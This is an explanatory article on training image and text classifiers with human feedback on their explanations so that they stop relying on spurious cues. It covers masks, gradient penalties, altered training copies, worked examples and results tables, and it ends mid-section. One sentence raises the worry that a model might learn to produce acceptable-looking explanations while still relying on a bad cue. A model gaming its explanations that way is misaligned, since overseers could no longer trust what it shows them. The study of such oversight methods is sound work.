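# Correcting a model's reasons as well as its answers: explanation feedback as a method of human oversight

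## Why correct answers can hide wrong reasons

Explanation feedback is a way of training machine-learning models in which a person judges a model's reasons as well as its answers. The person looks at an explanation of what an answer depended on, such as a heat map over an image, and marks the parts that should not have counted. Further training then makes the model depend less on those parts. The basic reason for this form of human oversight is that a model can answer correctly in every test its developers run, but for a reason that fails once people rely on it.

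The standard example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the systems, which produced readable if-then rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions could have sent home the patients who needed that care.

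The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. It knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected it, but it could not find out which similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer, readable model on 9,847 patients from the old study and found the asthma pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two similarly suspicious patterns that the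 1990s team had not noticed.

### Two rules, one set of labels

The labels in the pneumonia data correctly recorded whether each patient had lived or died, so relabelling would not have removed the asthma rule.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Two rules that give the same output on every training example have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one the model learns. That depends on its architecture, its starting weights, or which rule the training procedure reaches more easily. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) demonstrated this in *Right for the Right Reasons* with images of five pixels by five. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither condition held. Either rule alone was enough to classify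 every image correctly. Their network learned the corner rule each time they restarted training, and learned the top-row rule only when they penalised it for using the corners.

Developers normally guard against bad rules by testing the model on data held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't help here if the held-back data come from the same source, because the two rules agree there too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94.0% of held-out posts right. Much of its evidence was irrelevant text from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A second classifier, trained on data with many such words removed, got only 88.6% of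 the held-out posts right. But on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier scored 69.0% and the original 57.3%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse model.

"Posting" is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Asthma, by contrast, does bear on the risk of death, but in the opposite direction from what the model learned. Telling the model to ignore asthma would stop it from lowering the predicted risk for asthma patients, but the prediction would still leave out the danger asthma adds. Caruana and colleagues therefore suggested either deleting the asthma term from their readable model or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

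Spurious cues in images can be harder to anticipate. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from these two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. A model that ranked patients by hospital system alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test set. The hospital was easy to identify from the image because technicians place a metal token in the corner of the frame, often in a way particular to the site.

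To check whether the gap in pneumonia rates was to blame, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two systems. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Across the five sets, the Indiana score fell as the held-out score rose.

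Testing at a new hospital will expose many models of this kind, though probably not all of them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors using the methods of COVID-19 papers from that time and found that they lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Swapping the left-right markers between positive and negative images shifted the predictions, which confirmed that the detectors used the markers. But some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position in the frame, were predictive in both datasets, so some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts.

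### Three ways to show what an answer depended on

If labels and test scores cannot show which rule a model follows, someone has to examine what its outputs depend on. In this literature, an explanation is any account of that dependence, such as a heat map, a list of internal features, or a passage of written reasoning. The most common kind for images is the attribution map, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output.

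An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the output depended on, whether or not the explanation looks sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. A map that highlights the snow is a faithful explanation of this bad classifier. In practice, an explanation can't be completely faithful, because nothing simpler than the network fully describes what it does. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour for inputs close to the one being explained.

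Input gradients are the simplest of the common explainers. In a linear model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image: S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where S is the class score, I is the image and w is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of each entry in w as the map. A large entry marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. The method needs little computation, because it takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that the gradients can all be tiny for an input far from the boundary between two classes, in which case a person can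 learn little from the map about what mattered.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heat map of the image regions that count in favour of a class in a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small grids, often 14 cells by 14, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern appears. The method computes how strongly the class score responds to each grid, averages that response over the cells to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. The researchers tried it on a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine as its training data, but the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93%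 of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

LIME, the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works on any classifier without access to its internals. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, then runs the model on thousands of copies with random parts missing. It fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and keeps only a handful of parts. The weights of those parts in the linear model are the explanation. Running so many queries can be slow, and in 2016 explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. LIME can also miss a reason that isn't found in any single part. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned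 photographs "retro", where removing patches would reveal nothing about the tone.

Input gradients measure how a slight change to a pixel affects the model's output, Grad-CAM locates the internal patterns that support a class, and LIME measures how the output changes when whole parts of the input are removed. Because the three methods measure different things, they can disagree about the same prediction. Whether any of them is faithful enough to train on is a separate question.

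### One chest X-ray through the cycle

Explanatory interactive learning uses these tools in a repeated exchange between a model and a person. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divided it into four steps: select, explain, obtain, revise. The cycle extends active learning, an older procedure in which an algorithm picks unlabelled examples for a person to label. A radiologist, for example, might go through the cycle with a pneumonia detector that, like the network of Zech and colleagues, has come to rely on the hospital's metal token.

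The system selects an X-ray from a pool, either at random or by looking for images on which the detector is uncertain. A detector that relies on the token may be confident whenever the token is clear, so a search for uncertain cases could miss the images that would reveal this reliance.

*Explain.* The detector outputs "pneumonia", and Grad-CAM produces a map that is bright over the token in the corner and faint over the lungs.

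In the Obtain step, the radiologist agrees that the patient has pneumonia. In plain active learning she would only confirm the label, and feedback on labels can correct a model only when its answer is wrong. Here she also draws a box around the token. The box is a mask, which marks the parts of one input that should not affect the answer. The computer stores it as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one for every pixel to disregard. The mask applies only to this X-ray, because the token may be in a different corner of the next one. She does not have to outline the pneumonia. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that wrong reasons are generally easier to point out than right ones, and added that rewarding a model for using the right region does not guarantee that it stops using the wrong one.

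In the revision step, the developers retrain the detector using the mask. They can add a loss term that grows when the explanation gives weight to masked pixels. Or they can make several copies of the X-ray, fill the masked corner with random values, and add the copies to the training data with the label "pneumonia" unchanged, so that the corner no longer correlates with the label. They repeat the process with new images until the detector is good enough or the radiologist runs out of time.

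One box may not be enough, because a detector that can no longer use the token might get the same information from elsewhere in the image, perhaps from traces of image processing that no radiologist would see. Zech and colleagues also trained a network only to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and divided images from the National Institutes of Health into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of those regions were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

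### From highlighted phrases to masks

Researchers were collecting reasons along with labels before any of these explainers existed. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases in a film review that showed whether the reviewer recommended the film. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, though most annotators needed roughly twice as long per review. The annotators highlighted right reasons without seeing what the classifier relied on, so they had no way to object to a particular mistake.

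Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, credited explanatory debugging as the first method to include a model's own explanations in its interaction with users. Its prototype, an email sorter named EluciDebug, showed people which words drove its decisions and let them adjust the weights directly. This suits a simple model with one weight per word, but a neural network has no such weights for a person to adjust.

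Ross and colleagues offered a substitute in the 2017 paper that gave the approach its name. They were motivated by the asthma case, though they gave the predicted outcome as hospital readmission rather than death, as in the original. They called a model right for the right reasons if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. In their method, annotators supply masks, and the model is penalised for large input gradients inside them. They stated that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too, and the method depends on this condition. Masks are still used for this purpose. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, from 2026, uses them in training to control where a classifier's activation maps concentrate, and reports better test performance.

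Researchers disagree about how to use an annotator's objection to a model's explanation. Some penalise the bad explanation during training and expect the model to stop relying on the cue behind it. Others use the objection to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Sceptics distrust any training that targets explanations, because a model might learn to produce acceptable ones while still relying on the cue.

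## The case for penalising wrong explanations

A radiologist who boxes the metal token on a chest X-ray indicates that this part of the image should not affect the prediction, which the label alone does not show. Supporters of explanation penalties want to include that information directly in the loss function.

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, borrowed a parable to show how examples alone can teach the wrong rule. A father stands with his son on a motorway bridge and calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy is sure he understands, and he calls out at an old red Volkswagen Beetle, because all the sports cars were red. Ross argued that people who teach normally add explanations because many tasks are ambiguous without them, but machine learning usually supplies only questions and answers. Developers deal with this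 ambiguity by preferring simple models, building assumptions into the architecture, or collecting enough data to remove it.

In 2017 Ross and colleagues measured how much masks can help, using five-by-five-pixel images in which either the corners or the top row is enough to identify the class. With masks over everything except the corners, their network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 training examples. Without masks it needed almost 10,000. But masks over the corners alone lowered accuracy when the training set was small. They suggested that the top-row rule is harder to learn because, with four colours, the corners can all match in only 4 ways, while three top pixels can all differ in 24. Ruling out one reason doesn't teach the model another, which it still has to learn from the labels.

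Theorists have studied a related kind of feedback, in which the learner justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. When the prediction is wrong, the teacher names a feature that distinguishes the new example from the earlier one. According to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), Dasgupta and colleagues defined this protocol in 2018 and gave an algorithm with a proven limit on its total number of mistakes. A 2020 version allows for teachers who sometimes break the protocol, and its limit on mistakes depends on how often they do. These guarantees assume that the classes have a simple structure, so they don't carry over directly to deep networks.

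### The 2017 loss

The loss that Ross and colleagues proposed has three terms:

```
L =  − Σ_n Σ_k  y_nk · log ŷ_nk                        right answers
     + λ1 Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²     right reasons
     + λ2 Σ_i θ_i²                                     small weights
```

The index n runs over the training examples, d over the input features (such as pixels or words) and k over the classes. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ is the probability the model gives to a class, and θ stands for the model's weights. A is the mask, with a 1 for each masked feature.

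The top line is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The bottom line, also standard, keeps the weights small.

The middle line is the explanation penalty. For each example, it adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities and computes how fast that sum changes with each input feature. Multiplying by the mask removes every feature that the annotator left unmarked. The penalty then squares the remaining rates of change and adds them up, so it penalises a strong response to a marked feature much more than a weak one. Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and found that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

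An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators can cover only part of the data. If the masks cover every feature of every example, the penalty reduces all input gradients. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can improve generalisation by itself. The penalty discourages the model from relying on masked features but leaves them in the input, so a carelessly drawn mask does less harm than deleting the pixels would.

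The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant features, but no matching term enlarges them on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues gave two reasons for this. First, a good model should often have small gradients on relevant features, because a slight change to a clear-cut case should not alter the answer. Second, the target gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero, but no one knows in advance how large it should be for a relevant one.

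The weight of the penalty, λ1, must be chosen with unusual care. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-back validation data. But if those data share the spurious cue, this method may select a penalty too weak to matter. Ross and colleagues recommended raising λ1 until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their tests, this balance also gave the highest accuracy on data without the cue, and a tenfold error in either direction made little difference. With a much larger λ1, the cross-entropy had little influence and the model did no better than guessing. They used a value of 1,000 in most experiments.

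### A worked example with two features

A logistic model with two input features shows what the penalty measures. Its weights are 1 and 2, so its score is z = x₁ + 2x₂ and its probability for the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the input (1, 1), the score is 3 and p is about 0.953. Suppose an annotator has masked the second feature.

The sum of the log probabilities is log p + log(1 − p). As the score rises, the first part changes at the rate 1 − p and the second at the rate −p, which gives 1 − 2p in total. The score itself rises by 2 for each unit of the second feature. The penalty, before multiplying by λ1, is therefore

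(1 − 2p)² × 2² ≈ 0.819 × 4 ≈ 3.28.

A second model, with weights 3 and 0, has the same score and the same probability at this input, so if the correct label is positive, both models have a cross-entropy of about 0.049. The small-weights term is lower for the first model, whose squared weights add up to 5 instead of 9. Only the explanation penalty is lower for the second model, at 0 against 3.28, and it differs between the models only because the annotator masked a feature.

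However, the penalty can be zero even where the second feature affects the prediction. At the input (−2, 1), the first model's score is 0 and p is 0.5, so 1 − 2p is zero and so is the penalty. Yet raising the second feature from 1 to 2 would increase the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. The penalty is zero because the two log probabilities change at equal and opposite rates at that point, which cancel when added. Using only the log probability of the positive class would give a penalty of 1 at this input, but just 0.009 at (1, 1), because the log probability of a confident prediction changes little when the input changes.

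This does little harm in the logistic model because the same weight applies to every input, so a penalty at (1, 1) also corrects the model at (−2, 1). A deep network can respond differently to a feature at different inputs, so a gradient of zero at one point is much weaker evidence that the network ignores the feature elsewhere.

### Planted cues

In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and on data to which they had added a spurious cue.

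Decoy MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits to which the researchers added a four-by-four-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test images from the ordinary set. When the researchers masked the squares and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the ordinary set.

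The Iris-Cancer dataset combines two unrelated tables. Four measurements of an iris flower were added to each of 100 breast tumour records, and the species of flower always matched the class of tumour. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test records, accuracy fell to 81%. A network trained with masks on those four features was almost equally accurate with and without them.

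These two experiments used masks on the whole training set. The researchers also varied the number of masked examples in the five-by-five image experiment. To move the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, they needed to annotate about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data. With fewer masks or a weaker penalty, the network often used a mixture of both rules. But when they made sure every batch contained masked examples, 50 were enough, or 0.2% of the data. A network updates its weights on one small batch of examples at a time, and with so few masks, many batches would otherwise contain none, so the penalty would have no effect on those updates.

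The experiments show that the penalty can steer a small network away from a cue when someone knows exactly where the cue is. They do not show whether anyone would have found a cue that the researchers had not put there.

### A cue in real data

A study of sugar beet provided such a case. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, wanted to detect leaf spot, a destructive fungal disease, in discs cut from healthy and infected leaves. They placed the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths at each pixel, including some that people can't see. The data consisted of 2,410 samples, of which 1,906 came from infected plants. A convolutional network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes,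 so guessing gives 50%.)

That seemed too good for such a hard task, so the researchers made Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped them with a clustering method. The maps highlighted large areas of leaf in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones, even where the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

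Perhaps the best practical argument for penalising wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones is that an expert can identify a wrong reason without knowing the right one. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the mask for each image covered everything outside the leaf. She didn't have to say which part of the leaf was the right reason. Nobody could have done that for infected leaves without visible symptoms, since even an expert is unsure what a valid explanation would look like at that stage.

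The researchers changed the 2017 loss by weighting the two classes differently, because there were many more infected samples, and by penalising gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM gets its maps, instead of at the pixels. They chose λ1 by looking at the resulting maps. This avoids the flawed validation data but relies on the same kind of explanation that the penalty changes.

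After retraining, the maps highlighted the leaf, often the spots themselves. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%, as expected if the agar had been helping. No test images lacked the cue, so the researchers made some by replacing the background with a uniform value. When they used the average of the background regions, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%. Some of the gap may come from the unnatural look of these images, but that should not affect a network that ignores the background.

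The same correction failed on ordinary colour images of the leaves. None of the λ1 values tested, from 0.1 to 1,000, gave acceptable maps in every run. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network still used the background for some of its decisions. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images do not contain. For a penalty to correct a model's reasons, the data must contain valid evidence that the model can learn to use instead.

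### Penalties on other explanations

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) notes that later methods differ mainly in which explanation they penalise. CDEP, from 2020, uses contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of features through the network layer by layer to separate the group's contribution to the final score from everything else's. CDEP then penalises the group's contribution. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, this lets the penalty cover interactions between features, such as several pixels that matter only together. Another method, from 2021, uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained model, and with it the loss, would change if a training example had been slightly different. Input gradients, by contrast, hold the model's weights fixed.

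HINT (2019) rewards a network for right reasons. People mark the image regions that matter, and training pushes the network to rank those regions highest in its explanation. Schramowski and colleagues thought this useful when users are confident about the right reasons, but their own biologists often weren't.

Most of these methods treat everything in the masked area alike. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the small set of image regions that best supports a prediction. The model should keep its answer when it sees only those regions and lose confidence without them. The method penalises the most important region only if it lies outside the area people marked as relevant, and penalises other outside regions according to how much each one adds. The researchers report higher accuracy for image classifiers and for a model that clicks on targets in software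 interfaces, although the second result comes from a single run on a limited set of 936 tasks.

### The evidence since 2025

In its original form, the penalty has had modest results in recent tests. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, applied it to 1,830 photographs of men and women, with masks over everything except the person. The share of background pixels that the model's heat maps highlighted fell from 0.31 to between 0.19 and 0.23, but accuracy also fell, from 74.6% to between 68.4% and 72.4%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the penalty removed a background cue that still worked there. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found average gains of at most 1.6 percentage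 points from penalties on attribution maps, compared with up to 4.8 from methods that alter the training images.

Stronger versions have done much better. As the logistic example shows, a gradient can be small at the training example and large right next to it. Ghitu and colleagues address this weakness with R4, a method that penalises the largest gradient it can find on the masked features as those features vary within a set range. In the logistic example, letting the second feature vary by 0.5 around the input (−2, 1) would raise the penalty there from 0 to about 0.85. Finding the true maximum is impractical in a large network, so the researchers instead tried random sampling, a step-by-step search for the worst case, and a calculation that gives a guaranteed upper limit.

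They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. This is often the subgroup where the spurious cue points to the wrong answer. The table shows the results as percentages, using the best version of R4 for each dataset.

| Dataset and cue | No penalty | 2017 penalty | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares (Decoy MNIST) | 22.4 | 85.4 | 94.7 |
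| Skin images with planted coloured squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with a planted name | 0.1 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 |
| Plant leaves on agar | 52.5 | 64.8 | 82.3 |

The 2017 penalty beat ordinary training on all five datasets, including the last two, where the cue was already in the data. On the leaves, though, its results had a standard deviation of about 21 points between runs, compared with 1 for R4. R4 also worked with masks on only 20% of the training examples. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number, and masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed relevant features. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when the data contain several spurious cues, a model that stops using one may rely more on the others.

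The most striking result comes from a penalty that doesn't use input masks. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a large vision network, DINOv2, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. All 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the network could match every label using either the bird or the background. To locate the background cue inside the network, the researchers placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in the network's internal activity. They then penalised the influence of that difference on the answer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured influence.

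The researchers had to update the direction they penalised as the network changed. When they computed the background's direction only once, at the start, the network came to represent the background in another direction, which the penalty didn't cover. In a test of different update frequencies, recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

Fel and colleagues also tried the method on real chest X-rays, with a training set in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data, and the penalty closed most of that gap. But to find the drain's direction, they used 600 X-rays, including some that showed drains without collapsed lungs and some that showed collapsed lungs without drains. Drawing a box around the drain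 requires no such images, and a developer who has them could also add them to the training data.

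## The case for changing the data instead

The radiologist's box around the metal token also shows developers which part of the X-ray they can change without changing the diagnosis. Supporters of this approach take the annotator's objection as seriously as people who penalise explanations do. But supporters of changing the data use the explanation only to show a person what the model relied on, and leave it out of the loss function.

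### Copies with the cue altered

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure they named CAIPI. It follows the cycle of explanatory interactive learning, and their experiments used LIME to produce the explanations. If the prediction is wrong, the person only supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts. For each marked part, the system makes a few copies of the example that differ only in that part, gives them the original's label and adds them to the training data. It can fill the part with random values, switch it to an alternative value, or borrow the same part from another example of the same class. Borrowing would not help if the irrelevant part looks the same throughout the class.

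The two logistic models from the earlier worked example show why the copies work. At the input (1, 1), the model with weights 1 and 2 and the model with weights 3 and 0 both have a cross-entropy of about 0.049. Suppose an annotator marks the second feature as irrelevant, and the system adds the copy (1, −2) with the same positive label. On the copy, the first model's score drops to −3 and its cross-entropy rises to about 3.05, while the second model's cross-entropy is still about 0.049. The ordinary loss is now lower for the model that ignores the second feature, so no explanation penalty is needed to separate the two.

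Because the correction consists of extra examples, it works with any classifier, including those without gradients to penalise. A bad explainer can still mislead the person about what to mark, but the model can't lower its loss by producing better-looking explanations.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes, after adding grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST. A network trained without corrections got 48.2% of the test images right. One altered copy per training image raised this to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%. The 2017 penalty reached 85.3%, so the two approaches worked about equally well here. The researchers simulated the corrections and assumed they were complete. The random squares in the copies also closely matched those in the test images.

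The effect of the copies also depends on the model. On five-by-five images that either of two rules could classify, the copies had little effect on a classifier whose training spreads weight over many features, but they steered one that tends to rely on a few features towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

Explanations also helped people judge the system, even when no one used them for training. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions three times. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations eventually matched the rule, and 12% when they never did.

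Keeping the label assumes that the marked part is irrelevant to the answer, so the copies would not work for a feature like asthma in the pneumonia data.

### Flat at every training example

The 2019 experiment gave little reason to prefer altered copies over a penalty, apart from their generality. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) gave a stronger reason in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They argued that a gradient penalty can succeed completely on the training examples and still leave the model dependent on the cue, because a gradient describes the model's behavior only very close to one input.

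A simple function shows the problem:

```
f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.5 · sin(2π · x2)
```

Suppose that x2 is the spurious cue and that it is either 0.25 or 0.75 in every training example. The gradient with respect to x2 is π · cos(2π · x2), which is zero at both values. A penalty on that gradient is therefore zero, however heavily the developers weight it. Yet the output is x1 + 0.5 when x2 is 0.25 and x1 − 0.5 when x2 is 0.75, so the cue alone can change the output by 1.

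A network can rely on a spurious cue even when a gradient map of any training image gives that cue no weight. This could easily happen, since a spurious cue often has one typical value in each class. The network can be insensitive to small changes around both values and still use the difference between them to separate the classes.

Heo and colleagues saw something similar in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. After they trained it with the penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature near each training point, but it curved between the points. The boundary straightened only when they also penalised large weights heavily, which makes the whole function smoother.

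Two theorems generalize the argument. Both concern Gaussian processes with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Gaussian processes are flexible statistical models that assume similar inputs have similar outputs. The first theorem covers a model whose gradient in the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. It gives a lower bound on how much the output can still change when that feature changes, and the bound is small only if the model is very smooth. In a deep network, developers can't smooth the response to the irrelevant feature alone, so smoothing may also weaken the response to relevant features.

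The second theorem covers a model trained to give the same answer when the irrelevant feature changes. It gives an upper bound on the feature's remaining effect, and this bound falls as training covers more of the feature's possible values. Developers can therefore reduce the effect without making the whole model smoother.

The argument applies only to penalties computed at the training points alone. R4, a later method, penalises the largest gradient over a range of values, so it would detect the problem in the sine function, which has a slope of −π halfway between the two training values. Two of R4's three authors, Piratla and Wicker, also worked on the 2023 paper.

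### Training against the worst change

Heo and colleagues proposed to train the model on changes inside the mask, and specifically on the change that does the most damage:

```
L = Σ_n [ loss(x_n, y_n)  +  α · max over ε of loss(x_n + A_n · ε, y_n) ]

with every entry of ε between −κ and κ
```

The first part is the ordinary loss on example n. The second part changes only the features selected by the mask A, each by at most κ, and keeps the label y the same. α sets how much the altered example counts. With κ at 0.5, this training could move x2 from 0.25 to 0.75 in the sine example. The output would fall by 1 while the label stayed the same, so the loss would now reflect the model's use of the cue.

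The researchers approximated the maximum using random changes, a step-by-step search and a guaranteed upper limit, the same three methods that Ghitu and colleagues later used for R4. Averaging the loss over random changes is close to making new CAIPI copies at every training step. The guaranteed upper limit scales badly to large networks.

All three have trouble when the mask covers many features, and Heo and colleagues demonstrated this for random changes. Suppose a linear model predicts a number y from one relevant feature, which equals y plus noise with variance 1/K, and D irrelevant features, which all equal y exactly in the training data. Training adds separate random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D) and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D).

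With K = 10 and D = 90, the relevant feature gets a weight of only 0.1, and the irrelevant features share the other 0.9. Each irrelevant feature is much noisier than the relevant one, but the noise largely cancels when the model averages 90 of them. The same problem can arise with images, where a mask can easily cover thousands of pixels. A search for the worst change could avoid the cancellation by shifting all the pixels together, but the search becomes harder as the region grows and may miss the most damaging change. Replacing the whole region with a region from a different image would also work, because the pixels would no longer vary separately.

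The researchers compared the methods on three datasets with known cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Digits beside a decoy | Leaves on agar | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes in the mask | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
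| Search and penalty together | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The digits are a harder variant of Decoy MNIST. One half of each image contains the digit, and the other half contains a simple pattern that reveals the label in the training data. The halves swap places at random. Heo and colleagues made this variant because earlier work had found all the methods equally good on the original, so the penalty's low score does not mean it fails on small cues.

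Combining the two methods produced a much larger gain than either did alone, and gradient measurements suggest why. The penalty weakened the network's response to everything, including the digit. It cut the median gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the digit's. Perturbation training with the guaranteed limit kept the response to the digit strong, so although the decoy's gradient was 6.7, it was only about a twentieth of the digit's.

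The best result on the digits came from a method that includes an explanation penalty, which is some evidence against the view that explanations are the wrong thing to train on. That method also did best on skin lesions. On the leaves, the search alone did slightly better than the search with the penalty, but combining the penalty with the guaranteed limit did better still, at 80.1%.

The skin-lesion dataset also shows that a correction can make a model miss more cancers. It has 2,282 images of cancers and 19,372 of benign lesions, and about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of this fall is to be expected, because no cancer image had a patch, so an ordinary network could treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer, and the penalty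 was meant to prevent that. The extra missed cancers would still matter a great deal to a clinic. Combining the penalty with a search for the worst change gave 69.6% on the benign images and 70.4% on cancers, which is more balanced but still worse on cancers than the ordinary network. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for the penalty's accuracy on cancers.

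Perturbation training also did not fully stop the networks from relying on the patches. When the researchers painted over the patches in benign images with an average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with the guaranteed limit. If the networks had ignored the patches, painting over them should have made little difference.

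### Marking the right reason instead

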